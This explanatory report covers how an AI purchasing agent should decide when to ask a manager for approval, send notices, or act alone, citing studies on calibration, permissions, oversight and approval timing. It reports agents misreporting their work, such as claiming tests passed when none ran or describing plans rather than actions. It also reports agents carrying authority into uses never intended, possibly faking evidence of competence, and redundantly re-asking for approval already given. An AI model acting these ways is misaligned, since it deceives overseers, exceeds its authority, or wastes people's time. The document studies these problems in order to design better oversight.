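The cost rule needs a realistic value for e, and an agent's own estimate is often poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on Google's Gemini estimated after finishing their tasks that they had succeeded 77% of the time, but the actual rate was 22%. Asking an agent to look for faults in the work usually gave the most accurate estimates, though they were still too high.

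DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions with known human answers, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They compared each model's apparent estimate of its own accuracy with its actual accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons, or 66%. The average estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was about 80%, close to the true 78%, but that average hid large errors. Its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low in some conditions and up to 27 too high in others.

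The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. When told that a prediction was 56% likely to be correct, the smaller of two Qwen models was as likely to act as to ask. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached that point only at 92%. Neither size nor model family predicted these differences. A company that tells its agent to "ask if unsure" may therefore get very different behaviour if it changes the model.

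GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about whether to ask rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when the researchers told it that a mistake cost four times as much as asking and gave it more time to reason. They also trained the small Qwen model to calculate the expected cost, and it then made almost no errors as long as the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made up estimates and was right about 84% of the time. Newer and larger models may do better, but estimating e will probably remain the difficult part, since ordinary software can do the multiplication.

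The agent's confidence can still help the company decide which cases to review. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that such scores were useful for ranking cases but were not probabilities unless recalibrated against actual results. If the pump maker's agent reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time in such cases, the company should use 0.2 for e. One enquiry would then give $64, and the agent should ask.

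### Harms that have no price

Some harms are hard to express in dollars. If the agent invents a competing quotation to get a discount, the company may never find out how much the lie harmed it. A manager can choose a number for L, but a low guess would allow the agent to lie whenever the expected saving was large enough.

Tang and colleagues bar an agent from taking any action whose probability of severe loss exceeds a set maximum, whatever the likely benefit. The pump maker might bar its agent from acting alone when the chance of losing $25,000 or more is above 0.1%. In the invented figures, sending the drawings has a 5% chance of losing $40,000, so the agent could not send them alone, even for an excellent discount.

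Other harms are better handled by a ban than by manager approval. The agent should not make false statements, hide that it is an AI where the law requires disclosure, or send a supplier personal data it doesn't need. These cases require no calculation, and a manager should not be able to authorize a lie.

The cost rule also leaves out losses to other people unless the company includes them. If a seal maker spends three hours on a quotation and its staff cost $60 an hour, a pointless request wastes $180 that never appears in the pump maker's accounts. Adding this to the $400 raises the result for one enquiry from $16 to about $23. The agent would still act, but by a smaller margin. Leaving this cost out merely because suppliers pay it would be unfair to them.

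### Fixed limits and limits that change

A fixed limit is easy to enforce, and the company can tell suppliers about it. But it doesn't adjust as the company learns about the agent. Customers of the procurement startup Lio reportedly raise their agents' limits as trust grows. According to 鲍, Lio also uses people's early corrections to teach the agent each company's preferences and limits. Lio keeps human engineers involved in strategic supply contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

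This is a vendor's account of its own customers. It makes commercial sense, but growing trust isn't evidence that the agent has become more reliable. A good record on small purchases may also be weak evidence of how the agent will handle large ones, where the supplier has more to gain from careful bargaining and the contract has more terms to get wrong.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that a company should judge an agent by its uncorrected work when deciding whether to give it more freedom. Suppose an agent proposes 100 messages, a buyer fixes 15 of them, and 99 of the final messages are good. The agent's success rate is about 85%, and the buyer's corrections add the other 14 points. A company that looked only at the final messages would mistake 99% for the agent's own success rate and remove the buyer for that reason.

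A short record proves little, even if it contains no mistakes. A company needs about 60 independent cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. At five enquiries a year, the pump maker would need 12 years. It could collect cases faster by having the agent draft enquiries for past purchases and asking a buyer to mark them, although this wouldn't show how suppliers react. Under the cost rule, the agent may release drawings alone only if its error rate is below about 0.09%. Showing this would take roughly 3,200 releases without a mistake, so the agent can't realistically qualify.

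*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) warns that an agent's authority will only increase over time unless the permissions it earns expire. It also recommends a fixed ceiling on those permissions, because an agent may be able to produce misleading evidence of its competence. The ceiling limits the damage even if all the evidence is wrong.

Expiry dates also prevent old permissions from spreading to new uses. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found this kind of spread in 44 of the 695 incidents it classified. In 28 of the 44, agents with more autonomy carried access or authority over into later activities that the user had not meant it to cover. If the pump maker lets its agent share yearly volumes during the seal search, that permission should end with the search. Otherwise the agent might share volumes again a year later when it looks for bearings.

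A company can also tighten limits when something goes wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would let an agent keep its authority only while current evidence and conditions justify it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's permissions at once if its reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. Arora and colleagues recommend that a company retest an agent's permissions and escalation conditions, as well as its accuracy, after every model upgrade.

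Widening the agent's limits should require more evidence than tightening them. A false alarm costs the pump maker a few extra approvals at $30 each, while a limit that is too wide could cost it $40,000. It therefore makes sense to let software tighten the limits immediately but let only a manager widen them. The pump maker could start with five enquiries a year and raise this to ten if a buyer finds no serious mistakes in the first batch. If the agent invented a figure or a supplier complained, every message would need approval again until the manager had looked into it. Sharing the drawings or making the 12-month promise would always need human approval, however good the agent's record became.

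## Informing managers without asking for approval

If the pump maker allows enquiries, the cost rule lets its agent send one without approval. The manager may still want to know, for example because the current supplier might call to ask why the company is looking elsewhere.

Unlike a request for approval, a notification does not delay a step. A log is a record of every step the software takes, but it is not sent to anyone. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, describes logs as the richest source of information about what an agent did, but mostly useful to developers looking for faults. A company that only keeps a log can find out later what its agent did, but it hasn't informed the manager.

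### Four forms of notice

| Form | What the manager can still change |
|---|---|
| Notice before the step, with time to object | Everything. The manager can stop the email, reword it or choose other firms. |
| Notice immediately afterwards | The email has gone, but the manager can stop further messages, correct a mistake and call the present supplier first. |
| Daily summary | Less. A seal maker may already have spent hours on a quotation, and the agent may have sent more messages. |
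| Report only when something unusual happens | Only what follows the unusual event. The manager doesn't hear about ordinary steps. |

Notice with time to object is the sixth of ten levels of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At that level, a person has a limited time to veto the computer's action. A busy manager can't hold up the search by failing to answer, but the agent always waits for the full period. A day's wait costs the pump maker up to $104, compared with about $10 if the manager answers a request for approval in two hours.

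A daily summary suits routine work, such as chasing late deliveries. It is too slow for bargaining, because two AI agents could reach a deal between one summary and the next.

If the agent reports only unusual events, the manager can't tell a quiet week from a broken reporting system. A short weekly message, such as "14 emails sent, nothing unusual", solves this.

The cost rule can be extended to notices. Let q be the chance that the manager reads a notice in time, r the share of the loss that he or she can still prevent, and k the cost of reading it. A notice is worth sending when

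**e × h × L × q × r > k.**

For one enquiry, e × h × L was $16. If the manager reads half of all notices in time and can then prevent half the loss, a notice is worth $4. Reading it takes a minute, which costs $2, so the agent should send it.

For the drawings, e × h × L was $1,600. A notice after the agent has sent them is worth almost nothing, because r is close to zero. A notice beforehand is worth $1,120 if the manager reads seven out of ten such notices in time. A request for approval would also save the other $480, because the agent would not send the drawings until the manager answered.

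### Whether silence can count as consent

Some software already treats silence as consent. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that a timer will eventually approve a plan from the company's coding agent, Jules, if the user navigates away. In January 2026, Google added a second agent to review plans that no person has approved, according to Releasebot's *Jules Release Notes* (2026). Approval by default is reasonable for code that the user can throw away, but a purchasing agent can't take back an email once a supplier has read it.

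A manager who doesn't answer may be on holiday, so silence alone can't give the agent permission. Permission has to come from a rule the manager accepted beforehand, such as "you may ask new seal makers for prices one day after telling me, unless I object". The pump maker has no such rule, so notifying a manager would not have authorized the three emails.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) offers a useful test for such a rule. A principal, the person or company that an agent represents, can consent to otherwise disloyal conduct only if the agent discloses the material facts. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. "Enquiries about parts we already buy" would meet this standard, but "anything I don't object to" would be too broad.

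Silence can also affect what the company owes a supplier. Suppose the agent agrees to the 12-month promise without authority and then notifies the manager, who doesn't respond. The supplier might argue that the company has ratified the deal, or adopted it after the fact. Deborah DeMott writes in *Ratification* that a principal's silence alone is not consent, even if the principal knows all the material facts. But a court may infer consent if the company keeps the benefit of the deal, or if earlier dealings would lead the supplier to read silence as assent. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for US juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge.

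Some older US decisions are harder on principals who stay silent. In *Bray & Brother v. Gunn* (Georgia, 1874), Judge McCay held that if an agent disobeys instructions in good faith and promptly reports it, the principal ratifies the act unless he objects at the earliest opportunity. The Washington Supreme Court (1905) likewise treated a departure from instructions as ratified when the principal did not express disapproval within a reasonable time. *Bray* protected a human agent from a principal who complained later. Software doesn't need that protection, but a supplier could still try to use the same reasoning.

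A notice can therefore weaken the company's legal position if the manager reads it and does nothing. Knowing about an unwanted promise early is still better, but the manager should reject it in writing to the supplier, since telling only the agent won't inform the supplier. As DeMott notes, a principal who knowingly accepts an agent's earlier acts may also give it authority for similar ones. If the manager reads five notices that the agent has shared yearly volumes and never objects, the company will find it hard to argue that the sixth disclosure was unauthorized.

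### The duty to pass on information

Human agents have a legal duty to keep their principals informed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an article that uses agency law to examine AI, quotes section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under that section, agents must make a reasonable effort to provide facts that they know or should know, if they know the principal would want them or if the facts are material to their duties. Agents must also disclose their own breaches of duty. A human buyer who learned that one of the seal makers belonged to a competitor would have to tell the manager, even if the manager had never asked.

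This duty doesn't bind the pump maker's AI agent, which the Restatement treats as an instrument, not a legal agent. The pump maker can't sue its own software for failing to report something. *Governing AI Agents* points out that it is also unclear how anyone could establish what an AI agent "knows" or "should know".

The duty is still a good model because it depends on what the manager would want to know, whereas a list of reportable events covers only what somebody thought of in advance. The pump maker could use such a list and also tell its agent to report anything else that might change the manager's decision. To avoid arguments about what the agent knows, the company could treat the agent as knowing everything in its mailbox and in the files it has opened. The agent should also report its own mistakes, including any step it took without clear permission.

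### A notice for the pump maker's manager

After the first emails and requests for quotation, the manager should receive something like this:

> At 10:40 today, the purchasing agent asked three new seal makers, Firms A, B and C, for prices without approval. It did so because our present supplier is raising its price by 9%, or $16,200 a year. None of the three firms is on the approved-supplier list. The agent gave them our name, the seal sizes, the material and a rough quantity, but no drawings, exact yearly volumes or supplier names. It promised them nothing. It assumed that you are not already negotiating with the present supplier about the rise. The agent will forward the quotations to you, but it will not answer them or contact other firms unless you tell it to. You can use the link below to block its emails to these firms. Copies of all emails sent are attached.

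The heading includes the fact the agent would have the most reason to omit. The manager can use the attached emails to check in a few minutes that the agent promised nothing.

The line about assumptions draws on *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. They found the most errors with a summary of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The pump maker's manager may spot a wrong assumption immediately, because only the manager knows about talks with the current supplier.

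*PrivWeb* (2025), a paper on protecting privacy when agents use websites, describes oversight of agents as a combination of notification and control. The link for stopping the agent gives the manager some control. It should work through the mail system, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the agent obeying. Someone may also have to write to the seal makers, because under the Restatement, withdrawing an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority.

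### Notices that pile up unread

The main objection to notices is that managers stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

Recent studies support the objection. *Atlas* (2026) surveyed 14 researchers who use agents in their work. Seven received more output than they could fully review, 13 skimmed for what looked important, and only two read a run's outputs from beginning to end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who reached the questions about permissions, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Even so, 57.9% of the same group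 wanted lasting records or audit logs. People may want a record they can consult without wanting to read all of it. None of the participants was a purchasing manager, and a manager with less technical knowledge and more pressing work might read even less.

A company can send fewer notices by grouping them. The three enquiries belong to one search, so they need only one message. The company can also order each summary so that promises and disclosures come first and delivery reminders last. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that tools highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has accessed.

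The company can also reserve immediate notices for named events. *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, has a comparable mechanism, in which only events on a list may trigger a notification. There the notifications go to the agent, which can still check its inbox for messages it wasn't told about. The pump maker's list could include these events:

- A supplier asks for a promise, drawings or a signed agreement.
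- A supplier writes that it considers something agreed.
- The agent discovers that it has given a supplier a false figure.
- The agent has gone outside its instructions, or may have done so.
- A supplier complains or asks to speak to a person.

Everything else can wait for the daily summary. The second event is urgent because a buyer in the US has ten days to object to a supplier's written confirmation.

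Presenting an agent's work better may save managers time without helping them catch more mistakes. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 participants a redesigned display of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason to require approval rather than rely on a well-designed notice when a mistake would be expensive.

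### Records that the agent does not write

A manager who reads only the agent's account may get an incomplete or mistaken picture. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. On average, the reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so any readable report would have left out most of the actions. But a language model that saw only the report could recover only about a fifth of the log, measured by the types of action and how often each occurred.

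When an agent had departed from its original plan, its report also tended to match the plan more closely than what the agent had done. If the pump maker's agent planned to write to three firms and then wrote to five, its report might still describe the plan. Other agents reported results of work they had not done. One reported that all tests had passed, although the log contained no test runs. A purchasing agent could similarly report that it had checked a supplier when it had only read the supplier's website. The study covered only coding agents, so purchasing agents may leave out more or less.

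The log was useful for comparison because the software around the agent recorded each action as it happened. At the pump maker, the mail system can record recipients, times and attachments, and the ordering system records orders. Software should fill in these details in the notice directly, and the agent should add only its reasons and assumptions. If the agent reports three emails and the mail system shows four, the manager should hear about the mismatch immediately.

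The agent must not be able to edit these records. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes that the software that checks an agent's actions should also produce a structured record of each decision, in a form that reveals any later tampering. In tests of the core software, Tallam could reconstruct the decisions from the records in every trial, and the protection against tampering worked as designed. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent.

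One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The pump maker should therefore check orders in the ordering system, not in the agent's description of them. Even independent records can be wrong or incomplete. The company's mail records won't include messages the agent sends through a marketplace, so it needs to collect those too. If the agent promises 12 months of purchases in an email, the promise won't appear in the ordering system, so a person or a separate program has to read the emails to find it.

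## When in the talks to ask for approval

The pump maker's agent needs approval before it sends drawings or promises to buy for 12 months, but the company still has to decide when the agent should ask. It could ask about the drawings before it has written to anyone, when a supplier first requests them, or once it has attached the files to a draft email. Asking later gives the manager better information but fewer options, because the agent and the supplier may already have settled much of the matter.

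### Five moments compared

| Moment | What the manager knows | What the company can still undo | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first contact | The 9% price rise and any talks with the present supplier, but no other firm's price | Everything | Up to $104 a day, while the agent can do little but read catalogues |
| After replies arrive | Three quotations, including the 12% discount and its conditions | Nearly everything, although three firms know about the search and have spent time on it | Up to $104 a day, and a quotation may expire |
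| Before the agent shares confidential data | Which firm wants the data, why, and whether it will sign a confidentiality agreement | The same as after the replies, since the drawings are still in the company | Up to $104 a day if the supplier can't continue without the data |
| Before the agent offers a price | What each supplier asks before any bargaining | The company can walk away, but it can't get the drawings back | Up to $104 a day, again for each offer if the manager approves them one by one |
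| Before signature | The final terms, the test results and the checks on the supplier | The company can refuse to sign, but it loses months of testing | Up to $104 a day, and the supplier may lose patience |

The $104 applies only when the request holds up the contract. If the company is testing samples for several weeks anyway, the manager can take a few days over another decision at no cost.

Before first contact, only the manager has the most useful facts, such as whether the present supplier is about to withdraw the price rise. But the manager can't yet tell what a search is worth. A manager who refuses approval at this point may never learn that the company could have saved $37,800 a year.

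Once the replies arrive, the manager can compare the actual saving with the conditions. The company has not yet shared its drawings or exact volumes, and two other quotations are still open. If the manager has time to discuss the seals only once before the contract is ready, this is the best time.

A request to share confidential data can be much narrower. The manager has to know which files would go to which firm and under what protection. The agent should first ask the supplier whether it could work with less data, since the manager will probably want to know. If the supplier brings up confidential data in its first reply, as it did here, the agent can cover both the data and the choice of supplier in one message to the manager.

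The manager has to approve a price before the agent's first offer, because a supplier can create a contract by accepting a definite offer. If the manager answers messages on half of all days, each answer takes two days on average, so approving each offer separately over three rounds of bargaining would add six days and cost up to $624. A manager who approves a price range at the start has to answer only once.

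Just before signature, the manager has the best information about the deal but the least freedom to change course. A review at this point is useful for checking the contract for a wrong quantity or an automatic renewal, but whether the company wants this supplier at all is better asked earlier.

### Requests that come too late

Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, that a request for approval can arrive after the meaningful decision. This could happen at the pump maker without anyone breaking a rule if the company lets its agent do everything except sign. The agent could pick Firm A because it is cheapest, turn down Firms B and C, and arrange three months of tests before asking the manager to sign.

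The manager would have preferred Firm B, which has a second factory, and would have paid $5,000 more for that security. When the quotations arrived, choosing Firm B would have cost only the difference in price. Now it would also mean another three months of testing while the company pays its present supplier's raised price, which could cost about $9,450. The manager therefore signs with Firm A, the supplier the agent chose, and the company's records show that a person approved the contract.

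Software that checks agents can also intervene too late. Tallam distinguishes seven points at which it could intervene, from when the agent forms a plan to when the final record is written. Existing systems most often check an agent when it is about to use a tool, for example to send an email. This is the last point at which blocking the action leaves nothing to repair, but the software then has little information about the agent's goal. It can assess the whole course of action when the agent forms its plan, although most agent software has no explicit place for such a check. The pump maker can get much of the benefit by having its agent write down the plan and show it to the manager. The manager can then decide whether the agent may look for another seal supplier, which is a more useful question than whether it may send an email.

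*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value as an agent works. The researchers removed a piece of information from the agent's instructions and supplied it after the agent had used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally takes. They counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

In a test of tool use, agents succeeded 80% of the time when they knew the goal of their task from the start and 40% when they never learned it. Learning the goal 10% of the way through the task raised success to 78%, but learning it at 30% raised success only to 50%, and learning it at 70% did not help. Answers about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly. Agents succeeded 46% of the time with an answer at the 10% mark, 36% with one at the halfway point, and 33% with none.

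The result for goals rests on only 18 combinations of task and model, and the pattern was weaker elsewhere. The timing of answers about the goal made almost no difference in a set of office tasks that agents usually failed even with full instructions. In software repair, a very late answer about the goal still gave 71%, compared with 46% for no answer. So the study gives some support for settling the goal early, but it doesn't show that late questions are useless.

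The pump maker's manager may want a new seal supplier, or only a rival quotation to bargain with the present supplier. If a quotation is enough, the company needs no tests and has no reason to send drawings to anyone. The agent could ask the manager which is wanted before it writes to the seal makers.

Agents may not ask such questions early enough on their own. In 300 further sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) attributes this to how developers train and test agents. Most tests reward finishing a task but not pausing for good reason, so an agent that guesses can score better than one that asks. Newer models may time their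 questions better, but a company can avoid relying on this by deciding in advance when the agent must ask.

### A model of searching and asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) derives mathematically when an agent should interrupt a busy person. Its running example is a procurement manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, that may be in the records of earlier orders.

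Time is divided into periods, and in each one an agent can search the records once or do one unit of other work, such as adding shipping charges to the suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits. The manager is available in any period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. A task is complete when the agent has the missing information and no work left to do.

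The company wants to keep the total of four costs low:

- w for each period in which a task is unfinished (its "delay weight")
- c for each search
- κ for each question sent, because it interrupts the manager
- η for each answer, because it takes the manager's time

Let p be the chance that the records contain the information, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

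q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

Each failure makes it more likely that the information was never in the records, so this chance keeps falling. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the chance starts at 30%. It drops to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, 8% after three, 4% after four and 2% after five.

An agent with no other work left needs two limits on failed searches. One tells it when to stop searching and ask. The other tells it when to stop searching after it has asked and simply wait. Once it has asked, another search is worthwhile in a period when the manager is unavailable if

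q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

The left side is the expected benefit of the search. If the search succeeds, the manager doesn't have to answer, which saves η, and the task avoids an average wait of 1/a periods, which saves w per period. In Wang and colleagues' example, w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. A success then saves 3, so the agent should search as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, and it gives up after five failures.

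The number of failures the agent should accept before asking depends on κ, the cost of interrupting the manager. With the same figures, the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. When κ is 60, the agent searches for longer than it would after asking, because a success would still avoid the interruption.

At the pump maker, ten minutes of the manager's time costs $20, and a day's delay costs up to $104. Because interrupting the manager is cheap compared with waiting, the agent should usually ask for approval at once and keep looking until the manager answers.

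### Other work and withdrawn questions

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can have more reason to ask than one with little, even though it can keep busy. In their example, w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The records contain the information with probability 0.5, and one search is enough to find out whether they do.

If the agent has no other work to do, it should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager has to answer half the time. If it still has one unit of other work, it should ask immediately. When the manager is available, the answer arrives while the agent works and adds no time to the task. When the manager is unavailable, the agent searches. Under this approach, the manager has to answer 75% of the time.

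This is because work can continue while waiting for an answer, but not during a search. In this example, the extra work changes the best first move only if p is in the narrow range between 0.42 and 0.525. But the tendency is more general. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

Asking early works best if the agent can withdraw a question. Suppose the pump maker's agent asks how many seals the company bought last year and then finds the figure in the ordering system. It should withdraw the question before the manager spends ten minutes on it. If its software doesn't allow this, the agent may put off asking a useful question while it searches for the answer itself.

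In the same example, withdrawal lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. Finishing the task sooner saves 0.75 and running fewer searches saves 0.05, but sending more questions adds 0.50 and having the manager answer more of them adds 0.25. In the wider set of cases, withdrawal always lowered the total cost, although it increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of cases. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore reject the design with the lower total cost.

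### One manager and several agents

An agent that asks the manager a question also makes other agents wait. Suppose two agents are both stuck until the manager answers, their tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1, and the manager is available with probability 0.5 in each period. The manager should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a weighted delay of 2. Wang and colleagues call this added delay the pairwise price of shared attention. Answering in the opposite order would add a weighted delay of 8.

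For example, suppose delaying the seal purchase costs $104 a day and delaying the bearing purchase costs $26 a day. If the manager answers on half of all days, sharing the manager costs $52 when the seals come first and $208 when the bearings do.

The best order is less obvious when agents can still search. In another example, task A is urgent, with a weight of 4, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the information in the records. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which has a weight of 0.5 and which only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first while A's agent searches. That agent will probably find the information without the manager, which leaves the manager time for C. Giving each task a fixed priority score can't produce both orders.

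Finding the best decisions for many tasks takes too much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then add up the results to estimate the cost of each possible next step. They tested this pairwise policy on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks. It cost 0.07% more than the best possible policy on average and 1.87% more in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once and then asking.

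Most of this gain comes from each agent weighing its own costs. The pairwise policy saved only 1.1% on average compared with a policy in which each agent does this but ignores the others. In a separate set of simulations, the saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A manager with two or three purchasing agents probably doesn't need software to coordinate their questions, but a department with dozens of agents might.

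### The procurement trial

Wang and colleagues also had AI agents running on gpt-6.1-sol do the purchasing work. Each agent had four suppliers to choose from and had to pick the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit the agent didn't know. It had to pick out the current quotations from a list that included outdated ones, then calculate each supplier's total cost. A search gave it six documents, most or all of which were decoys, such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the manager and always gave the correct limit.

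Four agents shared each scripted manager. Wang and colleagues used two levels of availability and two search costs, with ten groups of tasks for each combination. These were the average costs:

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each agent for itself | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
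| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The agents chose the right supplier in all 640 purchases, recognised all 91 successful searches, and rejected all 276 sets of documents that didn't contain the limit. But the documents were clearly labelled with a status, an issuer and a revision number. A real company's records may be much harder to interpret.

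Coordination mattered most when the manager's time was scarce and searching was expensive. In that case, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with agents that ignored each other. But the standard deviation was 27.2 percentage points across only ten groups, which gives a standard error of almost 9 points, so the trial alone doesn't rule out a true saving of zero. Wang and colleagues calculate from their model that the average saving should be 9.4%, which is better evidence of an effect, provided the model's assumptions hold.

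The script also left out much of the behavior that makes real managers hard to plan around, such as misreading questions, answering hastily and asking for more details. Wang and colleagues note that people often deal with several questions in one session, whereas their model allows one answer per period. An agent that knows when its manager usually reads messages should have its questions ready by then.

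### Permission instead of information

Wang and colleagues study agents that lack information rather than permission. In their model, every answer is correct and lets the task continue. But a manager asked for approval can refuse, or can decide badly because the request came too early. The pump maker therefore needs to adjust the study's results somewhat before using them for approvals.

An agent can't find a new approval by searching, so p in the formula is zero and the chance of success is zero from the start. It might find an old approval in its mailbox, but *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents (2026)* ties each approval to a particular action and context and rules out using it as an indefinite authorization.

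This removes the main reason to put off a request. Suppose the manager answers on half of all days and the agent has two days of other work, such as comparing delivery times and collecting certificates. If the agent asks first and works while it waits, it will have the answer and finish the work in 2.5 days on average, compared with four days if it finishes the work before asking. Asking first saves a day and a half, or up to $156.

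Wang and colleagues show that when no search can help and the agents have no other work left, the manager should answer the requests with the highest delay cost first. This assumes each answer takes equally long. If some take longer, a standard scheduling rule is to divide each request's delay cost by the time needed to answer it and start with the highest result.

There is less reason to ask early if the manager lacks the facts to decide. If the manager replies "come back when you have the delivery times", the agent has to ask again, and the average total rises to 4.5 days. Even so, asking first is faster on average unless the manager sends back more than three quarters of such requests. The greater danger is that the manager guesses instead of sending the request back. A manager who approves "drawings for seal makers" before any of them has replied can't know who will receive the drawings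 or whether a simpler sketch would do.

The agent should therefore ask as soon as the manager could make a good decision, and do other work while it waits. For the pump maker, this probably means three requests:

- **Before first contact:** May the agent look for another supplier, and is the aim to switch or to get a rival quotation? A standing rule that allows enquiries can replace this request.
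- **After replies arrive:** Which supplier should the agent pursue, what may it disclose, and within what price range may it bargain?
- **Before signature:** Does the manager accept the final contract, including the 12-month promise, now that the test results are in?

The pump maker's agent has already missed the first of these moments, and the quotations are in its mailbox. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that an agent prepare everything, name the exact action and its consequences, and then ask. The agent could write:

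> Firm A offers seals at 12% below our old price. That would save $37,800 a year compared with the raised price. It wants our yearly volume, drawings and a 12-month commitment. Firms B and C have also quoted, and I have not turned them down. Do you want a new supplier, or only a quotation to show our present one? If you want to pursue Firm A, I need a separate answer to each of these questions:
>
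> 1. May I tell it that we buy between 2,000 and 4,000 seals a year?
> 2. Will you sign the attached confidentiality agreement, and may I send the attached drawing of the seal space once Firm A has signed too?
> 3. May I negotiate the price, up to the amount it quoted, if I state that nothing binds us until you sign a contract?
>
> I will ask about the 12-month commitment when we have test results. Until you answer, I will compare the three quotations and send nothing to the firms.

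Separate answers matter because the manager may agree to share the volumes but not the drawings. The agent must also not treat information as permission. *Authorization Closure Graph (2026)* describes a customer-service system in which a customer's reason for cancelling does not count as consent to cancel. The system shows the exact action and waits for a confirmation, which is valid only once and only if the action stays the same. Similarly, if the agent asks how many seals the company buys and the manager answers "3,100," the agent may not yet tell Firm A the number.

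The agent also has to recognize when the manager has already approved an action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in 144 simulated cases from personnel and IT work. In 24 of these, the user had already authorized the action. Without special instructions, GPT-4o carried out 79.2% of the authorized actions. When its prompt told it to get confirmation first, it carried out only 4.2%, because it kept asking for approval it already had. The rate rose to 91.7% with a separate program that checked each action, using another model to judge whether the user had agreed. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models didn't have this problem when given only the prompt. The pump maker should still test for it, because repeated requests take up more of the manager's time.

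### Stopping or continuing while the manager decides

Some systems stop the agent completely until a person answers. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, does this both when the agent needs permission and when it only lacks information. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, treats the two as different kinds of request. In its example, an agent asks which of two configuration files to change. Later it needs permission to restart a company's servers, and the software suspends it until an engineer agrees. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software that also suspends a risky request, saves its details and carries it out only after a person approves it.

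Stopping the agent until a manager answers is simple and safe, because a stopped agent can't act without approval. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph (2026)* warns that a process without a saved state cannot resume after the review, so the software must save the agent's progress. The manager can then answer after a long weekend, and the agent can continue from the same point. But the agent does nothing while it waits, so the pump maker loses the day and a half it could have saved.

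Other systems let the agent continue while it waits for an answer. In the coding tool Cursor, an agent can ask a question, keep editing files, and use the answer when it arrives. A company could handle approvals similarly, holding back only the step that needs one.

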